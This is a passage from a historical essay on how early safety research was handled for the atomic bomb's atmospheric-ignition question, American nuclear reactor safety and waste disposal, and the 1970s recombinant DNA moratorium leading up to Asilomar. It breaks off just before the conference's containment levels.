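Szilárd is best known for the letter to President Roosevelt that he drafted and Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. It led to a small committee and $6,000 for graphite. Wellerstein thinks the bomb would have arrived at about the same time without the letter, because the decisive push came in 1941 from British scientists who had concluded that the United States could build one. Szilárd wanted to protect people from a German bomb, but his main remedy, apart from secrecy, was for the Allies to start developing one first.

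### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, another member of the group, recalled the "great excitement" that followed.

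Some physicists feared that the bomb would set off nuclear fusion, the joining of nuclei, in the air. A bomb heats the air around it, so the nuclei in that air, mostly nitrogen, move very fast. Nitrogen nuclei have a positive charge and repel one another, but if two collide hard enough, they can fuse and break up into other nuclei, which fly apart with a great deal of energy. These fragments hit and heat the nuclei around them. If enough of those also fuse, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

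The air also loses heat. Nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, and fast electrons give off X-rays as they pass close to nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry energy out of the hot region. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain that the reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than radiation removes it. The physicists compared the two rates in a ratio that they called the safety factor:

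safety factor = energy lost per second as radiation ÷ energy gained per second from fusion

If the factor is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out. If it is below 1, the air keeps getting hotter.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller calculated this factor in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, dated August 1946. It falls as the air gets hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees. Even then, the air would lose 60 per cent more energy than it gained. According to Wiescher and Langanke, a bomb heats the air to a few million degrees, at which fusion is much less likely.

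The three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so in their most pessimistic case they assumed that any two that touched would fuse, and that every fusion released the largest possible amount of energy. They estimated that heating a dangerous volume of air would take more than a million kilograms of bomb material, even if all of it underwent fission and all the energy went into the air. They also found a second kind of cooling, in which X-rays leaving a large enough fireball collide with hot electrons and carry off still more energy.

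The report ends by conceding a "distant" possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experiments behind it.

### When the physicists did the calculation

According to the people involved, physicists were investigating whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere by 1942, three years before the first atomic explosion. That summer, Oppenheimer took a train to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, and Compton later wrote that they had agreed on the need for more experiments. Bethe meanwhile estimated that the reaction was extremely unlikely. Teller then gave the problem to Konopinski at Los Alamos, and the two apparently wrote a first report in 1943. LA-602, a later report on the problem, is dated 1946, and Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, an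 essay on risks from technology, dates the investigation to that year.

The first explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico, took place on 16 July 1945. Bethe recalled these events almost fifty years later, but a letter Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 supports his account. Teller saw no danger that a future hydrogen bomb would ignite the air. He thought the risk had been greater at Trinity, because "our conclusions were based at that time on longer extrapolations from known facts". So the physicists had reached their conclusions before the test, even if LA-602 does not reproduce the wartime argument exactly.

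The public heard about the question in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published a magazine article based on a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. (Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which does not match Buck's wording.)

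There are reasons to doubt Buck's account, which would mean that Compton set a condition for going ahead with the test. She was writing 14 years later, and her figure doesn't resemble anything in LA-602. The safety factor there compares two rates of energy, and nobody can turn it into odds without guessing how likely the theory is to be wrong. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and he wrote in the 1970s that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

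Bethe was right about the physics. In the early 1950s scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a new accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and found that it happened less often than the 1946 report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody had told the experimenters directly why the measurements mattered. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. The water would need twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the bomb would have to yield 20 million megatons. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.)

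The early documents do not fully support Bethe's certainty. Oppenheimer took the question seriously enough to make a long train journey over it, Teller admitted that the calculations relied on long extrapolations, and LA-602 called for experiments that did not take place until several years after Trinity. The physicists had finished the theoretical work before the test, and they went ahead without the measurements because the theory left a wide margin. At the test, the flash lasted so much longer than James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, had expected that he briefly thought the air had caught fire.

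### Castle Bravo

Nielsen compares the ignition calculation with one that went wrong. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. Of the two forms of lithium in the bomb, they were counting on lithium-6 for the yield and thought that lithium-7 would do nothing. Instead, the lithium-7 turned rapidly into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation and, Nielsen writes, killed many, though the number is in dispute.

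Bravo's designers had almost nine years of nuclear tests to learn from, while the physicists at Trinity had none. But the designers had to predict a yield, and their best estimate could be too high or too low. Konopinski and his colleagues only had to show that ignition would not happen even under assumptions that exaggerated the danger, so most errors in their assumptions would not have changed the answer.

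A worst-case calculation does not help if it leaves out a reaction. Bravo's designers left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the yield was two and a half times their prediction. LA-602 also left out a reaction. Wiescher and Langanke point out that neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14, and by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. That reaction could not ignite anything. However, an error as large as Bravo's, in the wrong direction, would have eliminated a safety factor of 1.6, although not the much larger margin at the temperatures that real bombs produce.

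### Forecasts from Chicago

According to CERN Courier, the Chicago laboratory had solved most of its main problems by 1944, and its scientists had time to discuss the world after the war. In November 1944, a committee under Zay Jeffries, an industrial metallurgist, sent Compton a report, *Prospectus on Nucleonics*. Much of it covered research, medicine and industry, including civil reactors. One section, an early example of societal-impact research, covered international relations and the social order. The committee warned that no country could count on staying ahead in nuclear weapons and argued for an international authority to control them.

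In June 1945, a second committee, led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilárd, wrote a more urgent report. The Franck Report argued that secrecy would not protect the United States for long, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic facts. The committee thought other countries might need only three or four years to overcome the American lead. It expected a surprise atomic attack on Japan to start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an agreement on control, so it proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. According to the Nuclear Museum, Szilárd then drafted a petition against using the bomb on Japan before the United States had published its surrender terms and given Japan a chance to accept them.

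The forecast was good. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. But neither report had much effect on what the U.S. government did in 1945.

Timing was one reason the warnings had little effect. The Franck Report reached Washington about five weeks before Trinity and eight weeks before Hiroshima. By then the project had cost nearly $2 billion, five times the estimate that Vannevar Bush, the government's chief organiser of wartime science, had given in 1942. Officials had spent years preparing to use the bomb in the war, so the plan was entrenched before the bomb had been tested. Within days of the report's arrival, four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, Compton and Fermi, advised officials that no demonstration was likely to end the war. The Jeffries committee had written seven months before the Franck Report, but mostly about the years after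 the war, and for Compton, who could not decide how the government would use the bomb.

Secrecy also kept the reports from Congress, the press and voters, who might have taken up their arguments. Wellerstein traces the Manhattan Project's secrecy partly to the self-censorship that Szilárd had started. Rules meant to keep the bomb from Germany now prevented Szilárd from warning the public about it.

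Others besides the Chicago scientists wanted international control. Wellerstein notes that Bush had pressed the Secretary of War to consider it during the war, and told President Truman in September 1945 that a secret race could lead to "a very unhappy world". The idea was common even among military men in the first years of peace. But it required the Soviet Union to agree, and American officials gave it up as relations between the two countries broke down.

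## Safety and waste research for nuclear power

Some safety research on nuclear power began before any reactor generated electricity. In June 1947, more than four years before the first one did, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme after the war, set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee. Its chairman was Edward Teller, who had asked in 1942 whether an atomic bomb might ignite the air, and who now spent six years reviewing reactor safety. In the 1960s, however, electricity companies ordered large reactors much faster than anyone tested their emergency systems, and the government put off deciding where the waste would go.

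### Trials on paper

Teller thought that reactor designers could not learn by trial and error. A fault in a car might kill up to ten people and a fault in an aeroplane 150, he wrote, but a reactor that released its radioactive contents could endanger a whole city. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) quotes his conclusion: "The trials had to be on paper." The committee asked each designer to imagine the worst possible accident and to design equipment to prevent it. Its members then tried to think of a worse one and rejected the designer's analysis if they succeeded.

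One engineer on the original committee objected that safeguards should rest on experience rather than theory, and he resigned after one meeting. Wildavsky later argued much the same, but in 1947 there were too few reactors to provide that experience. From 1951 the AEC also required a written report on the hazards of each proposed reactor, including the local weather, earthquake risk and nearby population.

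In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors and told the AEC both to promote the new industry and to regulate it. The AEC licensed reactors in two steps, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000), whose author was the official historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC's successor as regulator. To get a construction permit, a company had to give "reasonable assurance" that its plant would be safe, but it could leave some technical questions open. It had to answer them before it could get an operating licence.

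This arrangement let research continue during construction but required a licence before the plant could operate. But by the time of this second decision, the company would already have spent most of its money. The project was then hard to stop, because refusing a licence meant abandoning a finished plant.

A dispute in 1956 showed how the AEC would use its discretion. A group of companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it consumes, within thirty miles of Detroit. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had replaced Teller's committee, told the AEC privately that nobody had enough information to say the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The companies promised to do the missing tests, and the commissioners granted the permit by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted for the permit, said that waiting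 for reasonable assurance might delay "a very important program". When the governor of Michigan asked to see the committee's report, the AEC refused.

In October 1966 a metal plate came loose inside this reactor and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was injured. The accident supports the committee's doubts about the design. It also supports Wildavsky's warning that precautions can cause harm, because the builders had added the plate late in construction as a safety measure.

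### WASH-740

Private insurers offered $60 million of cover for each reactor, more than they offered any other industry. But the companies feared that an accident could cost far more, and they wanted the government to cover the rest. To help Congress decide, the AEC asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to estimate what a severe accident would do. The laboratory's report, known by its document number, WASH-740, came out in March 1957.

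The researchers imagined a reactor producing 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity about thirty miles from a large city. In their worst case, half of the radioactive material from split atoms escaped into the air. They estimated that this would kill up to 3,400 people, injure up to 43,000 and cause up to $7 billion of damage, depending on the weather.

They were much less sure how likely such an accident was. Some experts refused to guess. Others put the chance between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per year for each reactor, figures that according to the report had "no demonstrable basis in fact". The researchers used the most pessimistic guess anyway. At one in 100,000, a hundred reactors would have one such accident every thousand years on average. If each accident killed 3,000 people, that would average three deaths a year. Each American's yearly chance of dying this way would be about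 one in 50 million, compared with about one in 5,000 for dying in a car accident.

WASH-740 had more effect on insurance than on reactor design. In August 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover. A General Electric executive had warned that without this cover the company would stop work on a plant it was building near Chicago. The Act also made the advisory committee permanent, required it to publish its reports on licence applications, and required a public hearing on each application. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them to get the insurance.

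In 1964 the AEC asked Brookhaven to update the study, expecting that seven years of progress might lower the estimates of harm. But the new reactors were several times larger, so they held more radioactive material. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) reports that one estimate reached 45,000 deaths and that an accident could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania.

A consulting firm estimated the probability of a catastrophe from about 1,500 reactor-years of operation without one (ten reactors running for three years make thirty reactor-years). It was 95 per cent certain that the chance was no higher than one in 500 per reactor-year. At that rate, 1,500 reactor-years would produce about three catastrophes on average, and the probability of seeing none would be only about 5 per cent. The firm thought the true figure was much lower, but there was not yet enough operating experience to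 show it. With a hundred reactors, a chance of one in 500 would mean a catastrophe every five years on average.

The AEC needed a frightening estimate from the update to persuade Congress to renew the insurance, but feared that opponents of nuclear power would use it. Industry reviewers urged the agency not to publish the results. It never issued the full update, and the working papers became public only in 1973.

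### Orders ahead of evidence

In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million. The company expected to lose money on the plant but hoped to start a market, and it did. Utilities ordered seven reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966, 31 in 1967 and 17 in 1968. In 1967 nuclear plants made up almost half of all the generating capacity that American utilities ordered. (Walker's later history gives four orders for 1965, but *Containing the Atom* lists all seven.)

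Reactor manufacturers promised that bigger plants would produce cheaper power. They were soon selling reactors of 800 and 1,000 megawatts, although nobody had run one larger than about 200. Engineers called this "design by extrapolation", and it had worked for coal plants in the 1950s. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had issued construction permits for 38 reactors larger than Oyster Creek before that plant began operating in 1969. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew about sevenfold.

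Size mattered because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. Reactor fuel consists of uranium pellets inside thin metal tubes, called cladding, and water flows past the tubes to carry the heat away. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off energy as they decay. Just after shutdown, this decay heat is about 7 per cent of the reactor's full heat output. In a plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity, that is about 200 megawatts, the heat of almost 70,000 electric kettles.

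If a large pipe breaks, the hot, pressurised water flashes into steam and rushes out. Engineers call this a loss-of-coolant accident. The emergency core cooling system should then pump fresh water over the fuel. If the water arrives too late, the cladding overheats, reacts with the steam and becomes brittle. It may then shatter and let the fuel collapse into a heap that water cannot flow through, and eventually the fuel melts.

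In small reactors, experts expected the containment building, a thick shell around the whole reactor, to hold in the radioactive material even if the fuel melted. Larger cores produced more decay heat, but manufacturers had not enlarged the containment to match. In 1966 the advisory committee warned that a molten core might burn through the concrete floor and into the ground, an accident nicknamed the "China syndrome". An AEC task force agreed in 1967 that the containment could fail if the emergency cooling failed. The safety of people living near the big new plants therefore depended heavily on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested in a real accident or a realistic simulation.

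### The LOFT reactor

The AEC had been planning a suitable experiment since the early 1960s. The Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT, was to be a small working reactor in Idaho in which engineers would deliberately cause a loss-of-coolant accident. The original plan was to let the accident run its course. In 1967 the AEC decided to test the emergency cooling instead, and the redesign slowed construction almost to a halt for two years.

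LOFT also had to be done in several stages, because the engineers needed the results of each stage to design or interpret the next. They had to begin with small, electrically heated models, then drain the real reactor without any nuclear fuel in it, and only then try the experiment with fuel. In 1967 the contractor, Phillips Petroleum, planned to start the nuclear tests in May 1971. By early 1970 the AEC expected them in late 1974.

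Walker attributes the delay to several causes besides the redesign. Phillips managed the project badly and did not hire enough good engineers. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division, insisted that LOFT meet strict quality standards. Phillips complained that this made little sense for a reactor they were going to damage deliberately, but Shaw did not want a faulty part to spoil the results.

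The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) spending on safety research for light-water reactors, the water-cooled kind that utilities were buying, fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. The Vietnam War had strained the federal budget, and the AEC gave priority to the breeder reactor, which it hoped would provide almost unlimited fuel. Budget officials asked why the agency needed more money to study reactors it was already licensing as safe. The AEC replied that a construction permit was not a licence to operate and that many questions remained. But approving plants before the research was finished had made the research look less necessary.

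The manufacturers would not fill the gap. They were already paying for tests of their own equipment, and they thought their designs had ample safety margins. They complained that LOFT's results would come too late to be useful. Some also felt that the AEC should pay to answer the safety questions it had raised. The advisory committee wanted more research and wanted it sooner, but it had no control over the budget.

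### When the water missed the core

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four of the small preliminary tests. They heated a model core electrically, let the water escape and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure in the vessel blocked the coolant, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the broken pipe without reaching the core.

The model was a poor imitation of a power reactor. Its core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a real one, and it had a single loop of piping where commercial plants had two to four. With only one loop, water was more likely to escape through the break. But nobody had predicted the result, so it cast doubt on the computer programs engineers used to show that real emergency systems would work.

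Other tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory added to the concern. Manufacturers believed cladding would hold at temperatures up to about 1,480°C. The researchers found it became significantly brittle after two minutes at about 1,370°C, or after 35 minutes at about 1,070°C. The cladding also swelled more than expected, which could keep water from flowing between the fuel rods.

Stephen Hanauer, an engineer who led the Atomic Energy Commission's review of the problem, learned that budget cuts would eliminate the jobs of eight of the twelve researchers supporting the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) in Idaho. Colleagues had already taken the test model apart to build a better one. Hanauer asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?"

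The AEC kept the results from the public and, at first, from the congressional committee that oversaw it. The *Washington Post* reported the tests on 26 May 1971. The AEC's chairman asked the budget office for more safety money and got $2 million, but a senior colleague thought the programme needed $30 million or $40 million. In June, the commissioners issued interim rules without waiting for Hanauer's group to finish. The rules limited the temperature of a reactor's cladding in a loss-of-coolant accident to about 1,260°C and required designers to assume that any emergency water injected during the first rush of steam would be lost.

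The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics founded in 1969, called the rules vague and demanded that the AEC stop issuing operating licences. Some of the AEC's own laboratory scientists privately shared the group's doubts. Public hearings began in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half, producing more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule made only modest changes, including a lower temperature limit of about 1,200°C.

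LOFT's first loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel took place in December 1978. The emergency water reached the core, and the fuel stayed much cooler than the computer programs had predicted. The engineers had been right to trust their safety margins, at least for the kind of accident they had been studying. But the test took place more than seven years later than originally planned. When the small models failed in 1970, eleven commercial plants were running and the AEC was reviewing more than fifty applications. By the end of 1978, about 70 reactors were running, and American utilities would not order another for decades. The test could reassure people about those plants, but it came too late to influence their basic design.

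### WASH-1400 and Three Mile Island

In 1972 the AEC commissioned a second attempt to estimate the probability of a severe accident. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, and the final report, WASH-1400, appeared in October 1975. His team drew up "fault trees", diagrams that trace an accident back to the separate failures that could cause it. If a pump and its backup each fail once in every 100 times they are needed, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 times. The team combined many such figures and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. WASH-1400 concluded that nuclear power posed a very small risk compared with fires, dam failures or air crashes.

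Multiplying the probabilities of failures is valid only if the failures are independent. In March 1975, a technician checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, because cables for supposedly separate systems ran through the same space. Critics inside and outside the NRC also argued that Rasmussen had missed some paths to an accident and that the summary's claims were stronger than the data supported. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary.

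The 1975 Reactor Safety Study indicated that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk of a serious reactor accident than the large pipe breaks on which safety research had concentrated. The NRC did not give small leaks much more attention until after the Three Mile Island accident on 28 March 1979.

On 28 March 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The emergency system started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments, did not realise that the reactor was losing water, and cut the emergency flow to a trickle. About half the core melted before anyone restored enough cooling. The containment held, and of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor, an estimated 14 or 15 escaped (a curie is a unit of radioactivity).

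The accident therefore showed both a strength and a weakness in the earlier safety work. The containment and the emergency cooling, which researchers had studied for years, both worked. Researchers had paid much less attention to how operators would respond to confusing instruments. They had correctly identified the danger of losing coolant but had concentrated on one way it could happen, which is the kind of nearsightedness that Ord later described.

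They could have drawn on experience as well as foresight. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants without causing a disaster, but nobody had collected the reports and passed them on. The trial and error that Wildavsky recommended had produced the relevant small errors, but the industry had not learned from them.

Afterwards the NRC set up an office to analyse reports from working reactors. It required better training for operators, put at least two inspectors at each site and expanded research on small leaks. Engineers also used LOFT to study these leaks. The NRC also required plans for evacuating everyone within ten miles of a plant.

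### What late changes cost

Some retrofits reduced the power a plant could sell. Under the 1971 cooling rules, utilities expected to lose 7 or 8 per cent of the output of two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida, and 2 per cent at a plant near New York. Owners of older reactors had until July 1974 to improve their emergency systems.

The total cost of late safety changes is hard to measure, because other costs rose at the same time. The owners of Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts applied for a construction permit in 1956 and got an operating licence in 1960. The plant cost about $39 million for 175 megawatts, or roughly $220 per kilowatt. The owners of Seabrook in New Hampshire applied in 1973 and got their licence in 1990. That plant cost more than $6 billion for 1,150 megawatts, or at least $5,200 per kilowatt. Consumer prices rose a little more than fourfold between 1960 and 1990, so Seabrook's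 real cost per kilowatt was about five times Yankee Rowe's.

Only part of that increase came from late safety research. Protests, lawsuits and years of interest also added to the costs of Seabrook's owners. Massachusetts refused to help plan an evacuation, which delayed the licence after the plant was complete. New York did the same at Shoreham on Long Island, and the owner eventually agreed never to run a finished plant that had cost more than $5 billion. But regulators added the evacuation rule after construction had begun. If they had asked beforehand whether people could evacuate Long Island, the dispute would have cost much less.

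The controversy over warm water shows that utilities could make some changes fairly cheaply. Nuclear plants discharged heated water into rivers and lakes, which could harm fish. The AEC argued that it had no legal power over hazards other than radiation. Utilities at first resisted paying for cooling towers, but soon found that lawsuits and delays cost more. By 1971 most new plants on inland waters included cooling equipment.

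Supporters of nuclear power answer this criticism by pointing out that reactors have killed very few people for the energy they produce. Our World in Data, a research website based at Oxford, estimates about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, 3 from gas and 0.03 from nuclear power. A large reactor produces a terawatt-hour in about six weeks. The nuclear figure includes the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Estimates of eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl vary widely, but even several thousand would leave nuclear power far safer than coal.

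If those rates applied to American coal plants in the 1980s, a large reactor that replaced coal would have saved about 200 lives a year. A safety rule that delayed the reactor by two years would have had to prevent about 400 deaths to offset those caused by coal in the meantime. This comparison weakens the case for long delays, but not the case for studying emergency cooling earlier. Western reactors had a low death rate because of the containment buildings and backup systems that reviewers had demanded. The Chernobyl reactor had no comparable containment, and its operators had switched off safety systems for a test.

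### Nuclear waste

The AEC could say that it was researching reactor safety, however slowly, but it had much less to show for waste. Used fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and the agency knew from the start that every reactor would produce it. As early as 1957, scientists broadly agreed that deep beds of salt were the best place for it.

In a 1979 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Carroll Wilson, the AEC's first general manager, explained why waste research was neglected. He wrote that chemists and chemical engineers were not interested in waste because the work was messy and unglamorous, offered no career, and earned them no credit. People who could have started the research early had better-rewarded things to do, and nobody in authority required them to do it.

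The reasonable case for delaying the burial of used fuel did not prevent geologists from studying possible sites in the meantime. The fuel has to cool for years before anyone can bury it, the volumes were small, and the industry expected to recover plutonium from it for new fuel.

In 1970, under pressure from scientists, Congress and the press, the AEC announced that it would put the waste in an abandoned salt mine near Lyons, Kansas. It had not thoroughly studied the rock or the groundwater. The state geologist and other scientists objected. Old oil and gas wells ran through the salt, and a company mining nearby had pumped in water that disappeared underground. The AEC gave up the site in 1972. It had chosen the site before investigating it properly, and so lost the trust of the people it would have to persuade next time.

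Some states then set their own conditions for new nuclear plants. In 1976 California banned them until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of used fuel permanently, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983. The AEC had postponed research on waste so that it could build reactors sooner, and the lack of an approved disposal method now blocked new reactors in California.

Congress finally set a timetable in the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982. Utilities would pay a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, and the government would start taking their used fuel in 1998. The Act called for comparing several sites, but in 1987, with costs rising and candidate states objecting, Congress told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevada fought the decision for more than twenty years. The department applied for a licence in 2008,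 the Obama administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding the project soon afterwards. By then the government had spent about $15 billion.

The United States still has no permanent repository for used fuel from power stations, although it has buried some military waste in a New Mexico salt formation since 1999. Utilities keep the fuel in pools and steel-and-concrete casks, mostly at the plants that produced it. This storage has a good safety record, so the delay has done mainly financial and political harm. Taxpayers have paid utilities more than $10 billion in damages because the government did not collect the fuel in 1998.

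Finland began planning for nuclear waste disposal while its reactors were new. Its first four started up between 1977 and 1980, and in 1983 the government told their owners to choose a disposal site by 2000 and be ready to use it by 2020. The companies investigated several places and paid into a fund to cover the cost of disposal. The council at Eurajoki, where two of the reactors stood, could have vetoed the repository but voted to accept it in 2000, and parliament approved it the following year.

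Construction of the Onkalo repository began in 2016, in bedrock more than 400 metres down. Its operator, Posiva, applied for an operating licence in 2021 and started a trial run with empty canisters in 2024. The regulator was still reviewing the application in 2025, so Finland missed its 2020 target by a few years, a short delay for a programme that had lasted more than forty.

Finland had the advantages of a small nuclear industry, stable rock and a town that was used to reactors. But starting early also gave its geologists time to compare sites before choosing one, and gave residents a real chance to refuse. The United States tried to save time on comparing sites and getting local consent, and failed to secure the two sites it chose.

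### Building, testing and review since 2025

The NRC responded to the long disputes of the 1980s by creating a one-step licence. A company could submit an essentially complete design and get permission to both build and operate the plant, which moved most of the safety review ahead of construction. Earlier review did not by itself prevent delays or cost overruns. Two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, licensed this way in 2012, began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, years late and far over budget.

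Some companies have returned to the two-step process. In December 2025 NRC staff finished the safety review for a construction permit for TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. The review took about 18 months, compared with the 27 the NRC had first planned. TerraPower must still apply separately for a licence to operate, so it can start building before some technical questions are settled.

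One of the orders President Trump signed in May 2025 gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and required it to complete a wide revision of its rules by November 2026. It also cut the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the successor to Teller's committee, to the legal minimum. The advisory committee had warned about molten cores in 1966.

Another order allowed companies to build and run test reactors outside the national laboratories with Department of Energy approval, without first getting an NRC licence. It set a goal of having at least three of these reactors achieve a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. If the department or the military has tested a design and shown it to be safe, the NRC is supposed to offer a faster route to a commercial licence.

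Engineers can now learn from a working reactor before utilities buy dozens of them, which is an advantage over the order of work in the 1960s. The Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) should have come at that stage. But the Department of Energy, which approves the new tests, also promotes nuclear power, so it has the same conflict of interest that damaged the Atomic Energy Commission. A successful test shows only how a reactor behaves under the conditions its builders chose to try. If a company later sells a much larger version, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission will have 18 months to decide how far the small reactor's results apply to it.

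## The pause on recombinant DNA research

American utilities ordered large reactors before anyone had tested their emergency cooling, but biologists working with recombinant DNA raised safety concerns early. In July 1974, about a year after it became easy to combine DNA from different species, a group of them asked colleagues worldwide to stop some experiments until somebody had assessed the danger. The accidents they feared never happened, so the case gives some idea of what is lost when early caution proves unnecessary.

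### A monkey virus in a gut bacterium

DNA is the molecule that carries an organism's genes. Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. They usually put it into a bacterium by attaching it to a carrier, or vector, such as a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry) or a phage (a virus that infects bacteria). The bacterium copies the DNA every time it divides, which gives researchers large amounts of a single gene to study. Sometimes the bacteria also make the gene's product, such as insulin.

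In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus. His group also wanted to grow the combined DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab*, SV40 seemed harmless to monkeys, but it caused tumours in mice and hamsters and made human cells in test tubes cancerous. If bacteria carrying the virus's genes escaped the laboratory and settled in people, they might spread cancer.

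Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned Berg on 28 June 1971 to object. He later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who from 1975 ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Berg consulted other scientists and by the autumn had decided not to put the virus's genes into *E. coli* for the time being.

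Many laboratories were careless with germs. Researchers sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug to protect them, and handled viruses on open benches. Berg helped organise a meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973, where about 100 researchers reviewed the evidence. Some of it was reassuring. SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccine, and the records of several million people who received the vaccine showed no change in cancer rates. One speaker suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable for progress against cancer. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, objected that those who died might be people who had nothing to do with the research.

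### The Berg letter

Berg's method was difficult, so few laboratories could have copied it. But in 1972 Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends. Any two pieces cut with it will join, whatever organisms they come from. In June 1973 Boyer told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used the enzyme to combine two plasmids, each of which made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic. The next morning the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy put Berg in charge of a committee that included Watson and the virologist David Baltimore.

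In a letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, the committee asked scientists to put off two types of experiment. One would give a strain of bacteria an antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that it did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee also asked the NIH to draw up guidelines and proposed an international meeting for early the following year.

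The committee could not enforce any of this, and many scientists protested. Yet everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Szilárd's attempt to keep fission research secret had failed in 1939 when one group refused. But the biologists were asking for much less. With no war approaching, they wanted colleagues to give up a few experiments for some months, and had kept the list short partly so that others would accept it.

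### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 scientists met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with 16 journalists watching. Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted the moratorium to end without strict categories of permitted work. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, asked whether anyone there believed the research carried no hazard. He also led a discussion of biological containment, which means working with organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Some of the phage specialists stayed up that night and designed a safer phage on paper.

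On the third evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, described what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt somebody. His talk frightened many of the scientists at the meeting into supporting some kind of rule. The organisers wrote their proposals overnight and hoped to avoid a vote because they expected to lose. But only four or five people voted against the proposals, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen said later that people who disagreed had been afraid to speak, so more people may have opposed the proposals than voted against them.

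The organisers set out the result in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Their main principle was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They described four levels, each of which added to the precautions of the one before:

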